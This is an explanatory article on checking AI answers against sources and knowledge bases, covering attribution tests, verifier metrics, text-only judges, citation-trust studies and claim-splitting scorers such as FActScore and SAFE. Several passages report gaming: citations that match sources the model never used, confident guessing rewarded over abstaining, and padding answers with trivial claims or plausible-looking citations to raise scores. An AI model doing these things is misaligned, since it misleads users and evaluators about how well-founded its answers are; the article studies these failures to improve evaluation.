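# Verifying whether AI outputs are justified by sources and by the system's own knowledge

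## What it means for an output to be justified

An AI system's answers usually read well, but they may have no basis. Verification means finding out whether an answer has one. The basis may lie in the world, in a document that the system cites, or in information that the system absorbed during training, and each needs a different kind of check. For example, a library catalogue can show whether a cited report exists, but someone has to read the report to find out whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

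Most checks cover one claim at a time. A claim is a statement in an output that someone can check on its own. A verifier is a person or program that receives a claim and some evidence and decides whether the evidence supports the claim.

### How a language model produces text

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the words before it. In its example, the model receives "so long and thanks for" and assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the" and less to other words. The program draws a word at random according to these probabilities, appends it, and computes new probabilities for the longer text. After "all", the most likely word is "the", at 0.77. The model answers questions the same way. After a question about who wrote *The Origin of Species*, a good model gives "Charles" a high probability,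 and once "Charles" has been added, "Darwin" becomes very likely.

The probabilities a language model assigns to possible next words come from its weights, which are billions of numbers that training adjusts whenever the model fails to predict the next word of a training text. Facts enter the weights as a by-product, because a model that encodes who wrote which book is better at predicting sentences about books. A model's internal knowledge is whatever it can draw from its weights without a document, and the weights contain no list of sources for that knowledge.

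This procedure does not distinguish a well-founded sentence from one that merely sounds right. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3, a large open-weight model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, trace such errors to the training objective, and their argument holds even if the training text contains no mistakes. They turn the model into a classifier that counts a text as valid if the model assigns it a probability above a threshold. They prove that the model's error rate when generating text is at least twice the classifier's error rate, minus two corrections. The corrections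 are small when wrong answers far outnumber right ones and when the model's probabilities roughly match the frequencies in its training text. Both error rates are low for spelling because it follows patterns, but no pattern predicts a person's birthday, so if the date never appeared in training, the classifier can't distinguish it from the 364 wrong ones.

In a simplified setting, the lower bound on the rate of false answers is roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. Alan Turing showed that the share of items seen only once in a sample estimates how much remains unseen. If a fifth of birthdays appear exactly once in the training data, we would expect a model to get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong.

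The bound applies to models that have been trained only to predict the next word. Later training can lower the rate, but most benchmarks mark "I don't know" as a wrong answer, so a wrong guess scores no worse than declining to answer. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini was slightly more accurate than the company's GPT-5-mini, but it got more than three quarters of the questions wrong. GPT-5-mini made far fewer errors because it often declined to answer.

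In retrieval-augmented generation, a search program ranks documents by their relevance to the question, the system copies the best passages into the model's input, and the model writes its answer from the question and passages together. Jurafsky and Martin point out that this gives the model access to recent and private information, and gives the user a passage to inspect. But the model's weights still influence every word, so a given detail in the answer can come from the passages or from the weights. Some systems instead write the text first and then search for sources that match it. *Attribution, Citation, and Quotation*, a survey of 134 papers by Schreieder, Schopf and Färber, found that 58 percent of the methods that rely on outside sources retrieve them before writing and 18 percent only afterwards.

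### Five questions about one sentence

Suppose a user asks when the Marrowby Bridge opened, and the system replies that it opened in 1931, citing a county engineer's report from 1958. (The bridge and the report are invented.) A careful reader can ask five questions about that reply.

1. Is the claim true? Council minutes or a newspaper from the opening day could settle this, whatever the system cited.
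2. Does the source exist? Someone has to find the 1958 report in a catalogue or an archive.
3. Does the source support the claim? It does if a reader could accept the claim on the strength of that source alone, so the verifier opens the report and looks for the year.
4. Did the model use the source? Comparing the answer with the report cannot settle this, because the same year could have come from the weights. An experimenter has to intervene, for instance by changing the year in the report to 1947 and watching whether the answer changes too.
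5. Does the model itself hold the claim? Here the tester asks for the opening year neutrally, without the report, several times and in several wordings. If the model keeps answering 1931, that consistent answer serves as a working measure of its belief.

The answers can come apart in many ways:

| What happened | True? | Source exists? | Source supports it? | Model used it? | Model holds it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
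| The report gives 1931 and the model takes the year from there | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| The report misprints the year as 1937 and the model copies it | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| The report describes the steelwork and gives no date | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| The report gives 1931, but the year came from the weights | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| There is no such report, and the year is a lucky guess | Yes | No | No | No | No |

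The misprint yields a claim that is supported and false. A verifier who has only the report will pass it.

A claim can also be true but unsupported, and human writers make such claims too. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2023) gives an example from a standard dataset. The question asks which musical contains "You'll Never Walk Alone", and the reference answer, written by a person, is the 1945 musical *Carousel*. The passage that should support this answer is about Liverpool football club and mentions the musical but not the year. The year is correct, but the writer probably found it somewhere else.

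A correct citation to a source the model didn't use is the hardest of these to notice, because the source does support the claim when a reader checks it. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) introduced the distinction between citation correctness, which is whether the cited source supports the claim, and citation faithfulness, which is whether the model relied on that source when it wrote the claim. Up to 57 percent of citations in their experiment were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, added a control to an existing method and found a lower rate, about one citation in seven on questions based on Wikipedia. Even the lower rate matters, because users who check a citation and find it correct will tend to assume that the system works from its sources. That assumption fails when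 a source disagrees with what the model learned in training. If a system searches only after writing a sentence, the source cannot have shaped that sentence unless the system then revises it.

A model's output can also differ from the knowledge it holds. Jurafsky and Martin note that models sometimes answer wrongly even though the correct fact is stored in their weights, so one wrong answer does not prove that the knowledge is missing. The reverse happened when a model gave three precise dates for Kalai's birthday without having a stable answer.

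The usual word for all this, "hallucination", blurs the distinctions. Kalai and colleagues record two common definitions: a plausible falsehood, and text without grounding in the training data or the prompt. The misprinted 1937 is a hallucination only by the first definition, since the report was in the prompt. The lucky guess is a hallucination only by the second. "Fabrication" is narrower and means specific content with no basis in the input, the sources or the model's knowledge, though that content can happen to be true.

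### The "according to" test

Between 2021 and 2023, Rashkin and colleagues developed a definition of support called Attributable to Identified Sources. Its central test is whether a generic reader would affirm, with a chosen level of confidence, the statement "According to the source, X", where X is the sentence being checked.

A sentence's meaning usually depends on context, so the definition first settles what the sentence means. In Rashkin and colleagues' running example, a user asks for George Harrison's first solo album, then asks how old he was when it came out, and the system replies, "he was 25 years old". No source could support that reply on its own, so the annotator has to fill in the context to get the full claim that George Harrison was 25 when *Wonderwall Music* was released. Linguists call such a written-out meaning an explicature. The source gives Harrison's birth date as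 25 February 1943 and the release as November 1968, so the annotator can calculate his age and confirm the claim. Time is also part of the context, because "died over 15 years ago" is a different claim in different years.

A sentence then meets the definition under four conditions:

- the system supplies a source, or particular parts of one;
- the sentence has a clear meaning in its context;
- that meaning, written out, is a complete statement and not, say, a question;
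- the statement passes the "according to" test.

Annotators work in two steps. They first see the output and any preceding conversation, with the source hidden, and decide whether they can understand all of the output. They then see the source and decide whether it fully supports all of the information in the output. Rashkin and colleagues found it crucial to hide the source at first, because annotators who can see it tend to fill in vague sentences with its details. An output fails if the source supports only part of it, or if its wording misleads or changes even a slight detail. Five annotators judged each example, and the majority decided.

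As expected, answers were attributable far more often when models received the relevant document. On a set of conversational questions, models with extra training on such questions gave attributable answers in 87 to 88 percent of interpretable cases when they had the document, against 22 to 25 percent for similarly trained models that wrote without it. Pairs of annotators agreed about nine times in ten on whether an answer was supported. They agreed less often with two of the paper's authors, who rated a small sample and were stricter in ambiguous cases. Many of those disagreements were about names, such as whether the "mayer" in the document was certainly the John Mayer of the question. Judgments of support can also depend on background knowledge. A source that lists running times of 178, 179 and 201 minutes for three films supports a total of 558 minutes for the *Lord of the Rings* trilogy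 only if the reader knows that those films make up the trilogy. The "generic reader" is an idealization, so someone still has to decide how strictly to judge support.

Rashkin and colleagues deliberately leave truth out of the definition. They take the source as given, assign its reliability to a separate measure of source quality, and describe verification against a known source as "necessary but not sufficient". This keeps the task manageable because two people with the same two texts can usually agree on whether one supports the other, whereas judging truth would require them to research the subject and decide which other sources to trust.

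This test passes a statement that repeats the misprinted report's error, and it fails correct statements that the source does not support. When annotators checked the highlights that journalists wrote for CNN and Daily Mail articles, they could attribute only 54 percent of the interpretable ones to the article itself. One highlight put Blackpool at the bottom of their football league, which the article did not mention, perhaps because its readers already knew. A high attribution score is therefore evidence of truth only to the extent that the sources are reliable, and Schreieder and colleagues recommend that evaluators always measure factual correctness as well. The test also cannot show whether the system used the source, because a year copied from the report and the same year recalled from the model's weights get the same verdict.

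Programs that automate the test mostly rely on entailment. A passage entails a claim when someone who accepts the passage would also have to accept the claim. An entailment model learns from labelled pairs of texts to classify a claim, usually as entailed, contradicted or neutral. For example, the passage "The bridge opened in May 1931, two years after work began" entails that work began in 1929, contradicts an opening in 1937, and is neutral on who designed the bridge. Only entailment counts as support, because a source that is merely compatible with a claim gives no reason to believe it.

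### Counting a verifier's mistakes

Verifiers make mistakes of their own, and a few standard measures describe them. Suppose 100 claims each cite a source, and careful human readers have established that 20 are unsupported and 80 supported. A program then tries to flag the unsupported ones:

| | Unsupported (20) | Supported (80) |
|---|---|---|
| Program flags the claim | 16 | 8 |
| Program passes the claim | 4 | 72 |

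Hockenmaier's university course *CS447 Natural Language Processing* gives the usual formulas for precision and recall. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, here 16 out of 24, or 67 percent. Recall is the share of unsupported claims that the program catches, here 16 out of 20, or 80 percent. The F-measure is their harmonic mean, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which comes to 73 percent. Citation precision and citation recall are defined differently, despite the similar names.

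Specificity is the share of supported claims that the program does not flag, which here is 72 out of 80, or 90 percent.

Plain accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is 88 percent, but a program that never flags anything would score 80 percent on the same claims. Balanced accuracy removes this advantage by averaging recall and specificity. By that measure, the working program scores 85 percent and the one that never flags scores 50 percent, the same as a coin toss.

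Precision depends heavily on how common unsupported claims are. If the same program checks 1,000 claims of which only 20 are unsupported, with the same recall and specificity, it catches 16 unsupported claims but also flags 98 supported ones, so precision drops to 14 percent. Precision also depends on which class a study counts as positive. If "supported" is the positive class in the table above, precision becomes 72 out of 76, or 95 percent, for the same verdicts.

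Many verifiers produce a score instead of a yes or no, and the user picks a cutoff. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarizes performance over all cutoffs. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate as the cutoff moves, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported claim gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen supported one. If two unsupported claims score 0.9 and 0.4, and three supported claims score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the unsupported claim scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Chance gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Because AUROC measures only the ranking, a verifier can do well on it and still perform badly in use if the user picks a bad cutoff.

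## Why judging the text alone misses unsupported claims

Suppose a reader has to decide whether a source supports the sentence "The Marrowby Bridge opened in 1931", but cannot see the source. The system could have written that sentence from a report that gives 1931 or from one that gives 1937. The reader sees the same sentence in both cases, so any verdict that is right in one case is wrong in the other.

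A text-only judge is a person or program that rates an output without seeing the material it should be based on. Increasingly, the judge is a second language model. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) point out in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that general-purpose language-model judges usually receive the user's prompt and the answer, sometimes with a scoring guide or a reference answer, but not the documents the system worked from.

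### The lowest possible error rate

Suppose the same sentence appears many times, each time with its own document, and the document supports it in a fraction p of cases. A judge that always passes the sentence has an error rate of 1 − p, and one that always flags it has an error rate of p. A judge that sees only the text does best by always giving the verdict that is right more often, so its lowest possible error rate is the smaller of p and 1 − p.

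Guessing at random does not help. If the judge passes the sentence with probability q, its error rate is p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q. This is linear in q, so its minimum is at q = 0 or q = 1.

When p is 0.5, the judge is wrong half the time. When p is 0.8, it can lower its error rate to 20 percent, but only by passing every case, so it catches none of the unsupported ones. Its balanced accuracy is therefore 0.5, and no other value of q would raise it.

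A real collection contains many sentences, each with its own p, and the lowest possible error rate for the collection is the average of the lowest rates for each sentence. Suppose sources support half of the sentences 90 percent of the time and the other half 30 percent of the time. A judge that can tell the two kinds apart by their wording should pass the first kind and flag the second, and it will be wrong 20 percent of the time. So a text-only judge can beat chance, but only where the wording indicates whether a claim is supported, for example when an answer contradicts itself.

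### What the judge's own knowledge adds

Knowing when the bridge opened does not reduce the judge's lowest possible error rate. A judge with this knowledge can guess that a report about the bridge will give the right year, and it will often be correct, because most documents are right about such things. But it knows the same facts whichever report the system used, so its knowledge cannot separate the two cases. The knowledge does improve its estimate of p, which helps it pick the more common verdict.

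A judge that uses its own knowledge this way also checks whether a claim is true instead of whether the source supports it. If the report misprints the year as 1937 and the answer repeats it, the judge will flag a claim that the source supports. If the report describes only the steelwork, the judge will accept the correct year, 1931, although nothing in the report supports it. The judge also has no useful knowledge of a company's internal files or a document written last week.

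### The same judges with and without the source

The argument proves that a text-only judge must make some errors, but not how many it makes in practice. To measure that, Kumar and colleagues ran each judge twice, once without the source and once with it, keeping the model, prompt and scoring the same. They used seven public datasets covering question answering, summaries, translation, instruction following, arithmetic and checking single claims. The "source" was whatever the output had to respect, such as a news article, retrieved passages or the user's instruction.

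One example comes from RAGTruth, a collection of answers written from retrieved passages in which human annotators marked the errors. A user asked what it typically costs to add a second storey to a house. The system retrieved three passages and replied that they did not give enough information to determine the cost. A judge that received only this reply found nothing wrong with it in three runs. When the judge also received the passages, it flagged the reply because one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot.

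The reply reads as though it came from a careful system that declines to guess, and good style can wrongly improve an answer's rating. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that language-model judges often confuse separate criteria such as fluency and relevance.

Three models then judged 300 RAGTruth answers, 250 of which contained marked errors. They had to quote the faulty text, and the F-measure compared their quotations with the annotators' marks, character by character:

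| Judge | F-measure without the passages | F-measure with the passages |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.193 | 0.336 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.185 | 0.379 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.217 | 0.476 |

Opus 4.8 was the strongest of the three models and cost 10 to 17 times as much as Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without the passages, it still scored only 0.217, compared with 0.336 for Gemini with them.

The same three models judged 1,100 claims from LLM-AggreFact, a dataset where people labelled whether a document supports each claim. Their balanced accuracy was 0.565 to 0.587 without the document and 0.775 to 0.795 with it. Chance is 0.5, so the wording of the claims and the models' background knowledge together added less than nine percentage points. The text-only scores differed by at most 0.022, but three models are too few to show that a much stronger model would score about the same without the document.

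A judge that sees only the text can wrongly flag correct sentences as well as miss faulty ones. On a set of news summaries, Gemini caught 93 percent of the faulty sentences without the article, but it also flagged 80 percent of the correct ones. Access to the article helped mainly by letting it recognize correct sentences. The share of correct sentences it flagged fell to 31 percent, while the share of faulty sentences it caught fell to 84 percent.

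A text-only judge can become less accurate when it is given the question as well as the answer. On short factual questions, Gemini's balanced accuracy fell from 0.790 with the answer alone to 0.645 with the question added, and the share of correct answers it flagged rose from 20 to 54 percent. Kumar and colleagues suspect that the question led Gemini to generate its own answer and mark down any that differed. The two prompts also differed in wording, so the cause remains uncertain.

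Having the source did not always help judges. It raised balanced accuracy only from 0.614 to 0.639 on dialogues and from 0.689 to 0.700 on summaries of long documents, because judges do not always use the material they receive. On translations from English into German and Russian, the share of errors they found was 7 to 11 percentage points lower when they had the English original.

The study as a whole warrants caution. All three authors work at a company, Hosho. They wrote down 83 predictions before running the experiments and tested 81. Of those, 32 met the numerical threshold they had set and 50 went in the expected direction. They kept the predictions in a private repository, so outsiders cannot confirm when they wrote them. Many of the failures were predictions of an effect's size based on information theory, while most of the plain comparisons between judges with and without the source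 came out as predicted.

Some results also depend on how a program matches a judge's complaints to the errors that people marked. In one RAGTruth comparison, giving the judge the source raised the share of errors found from 65 to 91 percent under lenient matching, but lowered it from 95 to 92 percent under strict matching. The F-measures and the LLM-AggreFact results are unaffected because they use only the labels and scoring rules that came with the datasets.

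### How much of the source a judge needs

A judge can do nearly as well with a small, relevant part of the source as with all of it. On 166 RAGTruth answers, Kumar and colleagues gave the judge only the three source sentences closest to each claim, about 11 percent of the text. Recall under lenient matching was 0.908, compared with 0.927 with the full source, and false alarms rose slightly.

When the judge received a source for a different question, false alarms rose from 12.4 to 20.9 per error-free answer. Recall also rose, from 0.607 to 0.761, but only because the judge flagged more text and so caught more of the real errors by chance.

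Giving the judge a correct reference answer can also make it less accurate, which is a problem because many evaluation systems already have one for every question. On the news summaries, the judge reached a balanced accuracy of 0.769 with the article alone. Adding a human-written summary lowered accuracy to 0.618 and raised the false alarm rate from 31 to 70 percent. With the human summary and no article, the judge scored 0.552, about the same as with neither.

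This is probably because an article can have many good summaries. A sentence can be faithful to the article but missing from the human summary, and the judge seems to treat such sentences as errors. The problem disappears when a question has only one right answer. On the short factual questions, a judge given the reference answer reached 0.919, compared with 0.852 for a judge given the supporting text.

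### Revising an answer on a text-only judge's advice

Many systems send a judge's comments back to the model that wrote the answer and ask it to revise. Kumar and colleagues tested this on 1,080 responses to instructions with requirements that a program can check, such as length or format. The responses met 84 percent of the requirements before revision and 70 percent after one round of feedback from a judge that had seen only the response. They met 87 percent when the models revised without feedback, and 88 percent when the feedback came from a judge that had seen the instruction.

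The text-only judge's feedback led the models to fix 90 unmet requirements but break 331 that they had already met. In 185 of those 331 cases, the judge had flagged a requirement that the response satisfied. The rest were side effects of other edits. On a subset of 300 responses, the share of requirements met fell with each further round, from 85 percent to 68 percent after three rounds.

This judge had not seen the instruction, whereas most judges in real use at least see what the user asked. In a follow-up on the same 300 responses, the judge saw the user's request but not the detailed requirements, as if these were in a separate system prompt. The share of requirements met still fell by 8 percentage points. On factual questions, the share of correct answers fell from 77 to 73 percent after revision with feedback from a judge that had the question but no supporting text. A bare instruction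 to revise led to 74 percent, so the feedback itself may have done little harm there.

### People who rate answers before checking the sources

Human readers are in the same position until they open the cited pages. *Evaluating Verifiability in Generative Search Engines* (Liu, Zhang and Liang, 2023) gave an early sign of how this affects ratings. The researchers sent 1,450 queries to each of four search engines that write answers with citations. For each answer, one of 34 trained annotators first rated how fluent and useful it was, then judged whether the cited pages supported it. Across the four engines, 74.5 percent of citations supported their sentence (citation precision), and citations fully supported only 51.5 percent of sentences (citation recall).

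| Engine | Usefulness, out of 5 | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bing Chat | 4.34 | 89.5% | 58.7% |
| NeevaAI | 4.48 | 72.0% | 67.6% |
| perplexity.ai | 4.56 | 72.7% | 68.7% |
| YouChat | 4.62 | 63.6% | 11.1% |

Usefulness ratings correlated negatively with citation precision (−0.96). YouChat had the highest usefulness rating, but citations fully supported only about one in nine of its sentences.

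Liu and colleagues think copying explains the pattern. An engine that copies or closely paraphrases a web page produces sentences that the page supports but that may not answer the question. When asked whether cooperation or competition drives the evolution of society, Bing Chat repeated statements from web pages about biological evolution. An engine that departs from its sources can more easily write something that sounds relevant.

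The audit shows that annotators gave high ratings to answers whose citations often failed, but the correlation of −0.96 is easy to overinterpret. It appears to rest on four data points, since the four averages in the table reproduce it, and the usefulness ratings differ by less than 0.3 on a five-point scale. It also does not show that the better-liked answers from any one engine had worse citations. The engines date from early 2023.

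*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) tested whether citations raise trust even when they are invalid. In this preregistered experiment, 4,927 people, representative of US adults, read AI-written search answers on topics such as gun control and vaccines. The study randomly varied whether an answer had reference links and whether those links were valid or were broken or invented. Links raised trust, and invalid links raised it as much as valid ones. This was a laboratory study of nine questions about public affairs, and the effect was statistically significant on only three.

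In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) let 303 participants ask their own questions and gave them answers with zero, one or five citations. Some participants got relevant links and others got links taken at random from other people's questions. Even random citations raised trust, though relevant ones raised it more. Five citations raised trust no more than one did. Participants looked at the citations on only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had any, and those who checked more often reported lower trust. The random links may have reduced trust somewhat because their addresses were visibly about something else, whereas an invented reference can look relevant.

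Votes between competing answers provide more mixed evidence. In *Search Arena* (Miroyan, Wu and colleagues, 2025), members of the public put questions to two anonymous AI search systems and cast about 12,000 votes for the better answer. The analysis gives each feature of an answer a coefficient, which is positive if answers with more of that feature tended to win. The coefficient was 0.29 for citations that supported their claim and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so voters hardly distinguished between them. Citations that contradicted the claim had no clear effect. These results are correlations, based on about 800 conversations in which a language model classified the citations.

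Users also showed no significant preference for answers citing higher-quality outlets when both competing answers cited news, according to *News Source Citing Patterns in AI Search Systems* (2025), though the number of citations stopped mattering in these cases too.

Experts seem more discerning when they choose between answers in their own field. *SciArena* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) collected more than 20,000 votes from researchers on answers about scientific literature. Supporting citations had a coefficient of 0.155, and irrelevant or contradicting ones had −0.154. The number of citations hardly mattered, with a coefficient of 0.039, compared with the 0.209 Miroyan and colleagues found for the general public. However, expertise may not always prevent a preference for answers with more citations. *OmniScientist* (2025), which also collected votes on literature reviews, reports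 that answers with more citations consistently scored higher, even when they discussed each reference only briefly.

*On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed 12,249 of the SciArena votes, controlling for the length and content of the answers. Researchers somewhat preferred answers that drew on a wider range of sources, but somewhat disliked answers with more citations in total. In a second dataset of 169 comparisons, experts also marked answers down when in-text citations did not match the reference list. Four language models judged the same answers without access to the sources and did not clearly penalise these mismatches.

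Hou and colleagues then damaged the reference lists to test which errors these models detect. When they shuffled the words of the titles or changed the publication years, the models' preference for the damaged answer dropped by 6 to 20 percentage points. When they swapped the web addresses, so that each title pointed to the wrong page, the preference dropped by only 2 to 4 points. A judge can see a scrambled title in the text, but usually has to open a link to find out that it leads to the wrong page.

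Developers use preferences like these, from people and from models, to train new systems. A system trained on the preferences of judges who never open the sources can get higher ratings by adding citations that only look right. Hou and colleagues recommend giving model judges access to the cited documents and giving human judges clear instructions for assessing citations.

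## Checking claims against a reference knowledge base

Many answers cite no source, and a cited source may be wrong. A verifier can instead compare the answer with a reference knowledge base, a collection of texts or recorded facts that serves as the standard for the check. Wikipedia is a common choice. The check is meant to establish whether a claim is true, but the knowledge base limits how well it can do so.

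Most programs that check a response against a knowledge base first split it into claims and rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own. They then drop claims that can't be checked, retrieve evidence for the rest, decide whether the evidence supports each claim, and combine the verdicts into a score.

### From a response to a list of claims

*CREDENCE* (Tran, Mai and Le, 2026) gives the example of a sentence that dates Albert Einstein's theory of special relativity to 1905 and his Nobel Prize in Physics to 1921. A language model splits the sentence at "and" into two claims. The second claim begins with "He", which another program replaces with "Albert Einstein".

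That program also checks that each claim makes only one assertion, that every name, date and number in the sentence appears in at least one claim, and that no two claims mean nearly the same thing. To find double assertions, it analyses the grammar and looks for parts with their own subject and verb, because a search for the word "and" would also flag phrases like "Paris and Berlin", which only joins two names. On 200 claims that Tran and colleagues checked by hand, the program's false-positive rate was 4 percent, compared with 19 percent for a search for words such as "and" and "because".

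Fixed rules repair most of the faults. If the rules fail, the language model may revise its list once. Tran and colleagues allow only one revision because a model can correctly split one double claim while creating another.

The next step removes opinions, instructions and phrases that only guide the reader. "The bridge is lovely" can go, but "The lovely bridge opened in 1931" has to stay because someone can check the year. Claims removed by mistake are easy to overlook because they never get a verdict.

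For each remaining claim, the program searches the knowledge base, usually with the claim as the query. It passes the best results to an entailment model or a general language model, which returns "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". These verdicts can be wrong even when the evidence is good.

### How splitting changes the score

Suppose a response contains the Einstein sentence but gives 1915 for special relativity. The share of supported claims then depends on how finely the program splits the sentence:

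| Splitting | Claims | Supported | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole sentence | 1 | 0 | 0% |
| One claim about the theory, one about the prize | 2 | 1 | 50% |
| Einstein published the theory; he did so in 1915; he won a Nobel Prize; it was in physics; it was the prize for 1921 | 5 | 4 | 80% |

The sentence contains one wrong year in every row. Scores are therefore comparable only if the same program split all the responses. A model can also raise its score by surrounding a doubtful claim with facts that are easy to get right.

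If a program splits a response into large claims, one wrong detail can make a claim fail even when its other details are correct, and the user doesn't learn which part failed. Splitting the response very finely can change its meaning. If a response says that, according to a disputed report, the bridge opened in 1931, and the program extracts "The bridge opened in 1931", the verifier judges a stronger claim than the one the system made.

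### FActScore and F1 at K

Sewon Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 and tested it on biographies, with Wikipedia as the knowledge base. A response's score is the share of its claims that the base supports:

FActScore = supported claims ÷ all claims

A model's score is the average over its responses, excluding prompts it declined to answer. Because the score measures only precision, a model can get 100 percent by writing one safe sentence about each person.

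Jerry Wei and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator. SAFE looks for evidence with Google Search instead of Wikipedia and drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. Its score, F1 at K, also depends on how many supported claims a response contains. K is the number of supported claims that a user is assumed to want. If S claims are supported and N are not, then:

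- precision = S ÷ (S + N)
- recall at K = S ÷ K, or 1 if S is larger than K
- F1 at K = the harmonic mean of the two, or 0 if S is 0

If a response has 10 claims, 8 of them supported, and K is 20, precision is 8/10, or 0.8, and recall is 8/20, or 0.4. F1 at K is then 2 × 0.8 × 0.4 ÷ 1.2, or about 0.53, while FActScore would be 0.8.

The result depends heavily on K. With K at 8, recall would be 1 and F1 would rise to 0.89 for the same text. Recall at K also depends only on how many supported claims the response makes, not on which ones. If the writer adds 12 true but trivial claims about the subject, S rises to 20 and F1 at K rises from 0.53 to 0.95, even if the response omits the one fact the user needed.

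### Checking fewer claims

Checking every small claim takes a lot of work. In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to run several methods on 380 long responses. SAFE, one of these methods, extracted an average of 94 claims per response and searched the web for each.

VeriScore (Song et al., 2024) extracts only verifiable claims. It reads each sentence together with its neighbours, so the claims make sense on their own without a separate rewriting step. It still scores responses with F1 at K, but sets K to the median number of claims in responses to similar prompts. On the same 380 responses, it extracted 34 claims per response.

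ElementCheck works sentence by sentence and looks more closely only at complicated sentences. It builds a small graph of a sentence by listing the people, things and dates in it and linking the pairs that the sentence connects. It then measures the graph's diameter, the number of links between the two items that are furthest apart. In the Einstein sentence, if the program links 1905 to the theory and 1921 to the prize, the path from 1905 to 1921 runs through the theory, Einstein and the prize, so the diameter is four.

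If the graph is connected and its diameter is at most three, a language model judges the sentence as a whole. Otherwise, the model judges each linked pair, with the full sentence as context. The sentence is refuted if any pair is refuted, and supported if every pair is supported. If some pairs lack evidence, the program writes them out as new claims, searches again and judges those claims.

| Method | Units checked per response | Searches per response | Sentences with a verdict | Balanced accuracy |
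|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAFE | 94.0 | 94.0 | 96.4% | 53.5% |
| VeriScore | 33.6 | 33.6 | 73.5% | 64.5% |
| ElementCheck | 17.5 | 21.3 | 80.9% | 64.8% |

The counts are for the 380 responses, and the percentages are averages that also include two scientific datasets. Wang and colleagues rank the methods by multiplying the last two columns, which gives 52.4 for ElementCheck, 51.6 for SAFE and 47.4 for VeriScore. SAFE's verdicts are only slightly better than a coin toss, but it does well on this measure because it gives a verdict on nearly every sentence.

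A fairer comparison uses the 2,468 sentences on which ElementCheck, VeriScore and a third method all gave verdicts. ElementCheck and VeriScore were about equally good at separating supported sentences from the rest, with balanced accuracies of 73.8 and 74.4 percent. When they also had to separate refuted sentences from those with too little evidence, ElementCheck did better, at 57.1 percent against 51.8. So its main advantages over VeriScore here are that it uses fewer searches, covers more sentences and gives a more informative verdict.

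When Wang and colleagues gave the model only the top ten search results for each sentence, it caught 16 percent of the unsupported sentences. Adding a second search for the unresolved parts raised this to 52 percent. Doubling the first set of results to twenty, without a second search, lowered the figure from 16 to 11 percent, possibly because the extra text was mostly irrelevant. Using the graph to choose which sentences needed a second search cut the share searched twice from 59 to 21 percent, with no loss of balanced accuracy.

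### Text collections, the web and knowledge graphs

A fixed text collection, such as a saved copy of Wikipedia, gives repeatable results because anyone can rerun the check on the same passages. It covers famous people well but obscure subjects, such as local bridges, poorly. The open web covers far more and includes recent events, but its pages vary in quality, and results change with the day and the search engine. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), a set of four factuality tests from Google, gives every model the same search engine because performance depends so much on the search tool. The performance of verifiers that search the web also depends heavily on the search tool.

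A knowledge graph stores facts as triples of subject, relation and object, such as (Marrowby Bridge, opening year, 1931). To check a claim about when the bridge opened, a program turns the claim into a triple, finds the entry for the right bridge, matches "opened" to one of the graph's relations and looks up the value. The program doesn't have to interpret any passages, and anyone can inspect the entry behind the verdict.

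Most of the difficulty is in turning the claim into a triple. Two bridges may share a name, and "opened" may mean opened to pedestrians or to cars. Some claims hardly fit the format, such as the claim that the bridge opened in 1931 despite protests from ferry owners. ElementCheck's graphs differ from a reference knowledge base because they only record which items a sentence connects and contain no independent facts to check the sentence against.

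Knowledge graphs are well suited to questions that combine several facts. Cheng and colleagues built 356 test questions by following chains of relations in Google's Knowledge Graph. One question is which film written by the creator of the television series *The Sopranos* came out first. The program goes from the series to its creator, then to the creator's films and their release dates, and picks the earliest, *Grave of the Vampire*.

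### When an entry is missing

If *Grave of the Vampire* were missing from the graph, the same procedure would return a later film, and a grader that relied on it would mark the correct answer wrong.

A missing entry shows that a claim is false only if the knowledge base contains every true fact of that kind. An official list of a parliament's members is complete, so anyone not on it is not a member. But an encyclopaedia article that names no architect for a bridge doesn't show that the bridge had none. Database researchers use the term "closed-world assumption" for the assumption that everything unrecorded is false. It can be safe for one relation and unsafe for another in the same knowledge base, as with a graph that lists every US president but few of their schoolteachers.

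An incomplete knowledge base can still refute some claims. A person has only one date of birth, so a reliable entry with a different date refutes the claimed one. But a screenwriter can write many films, so an entry crediting them with one film does not count against a claim that they wrote another.

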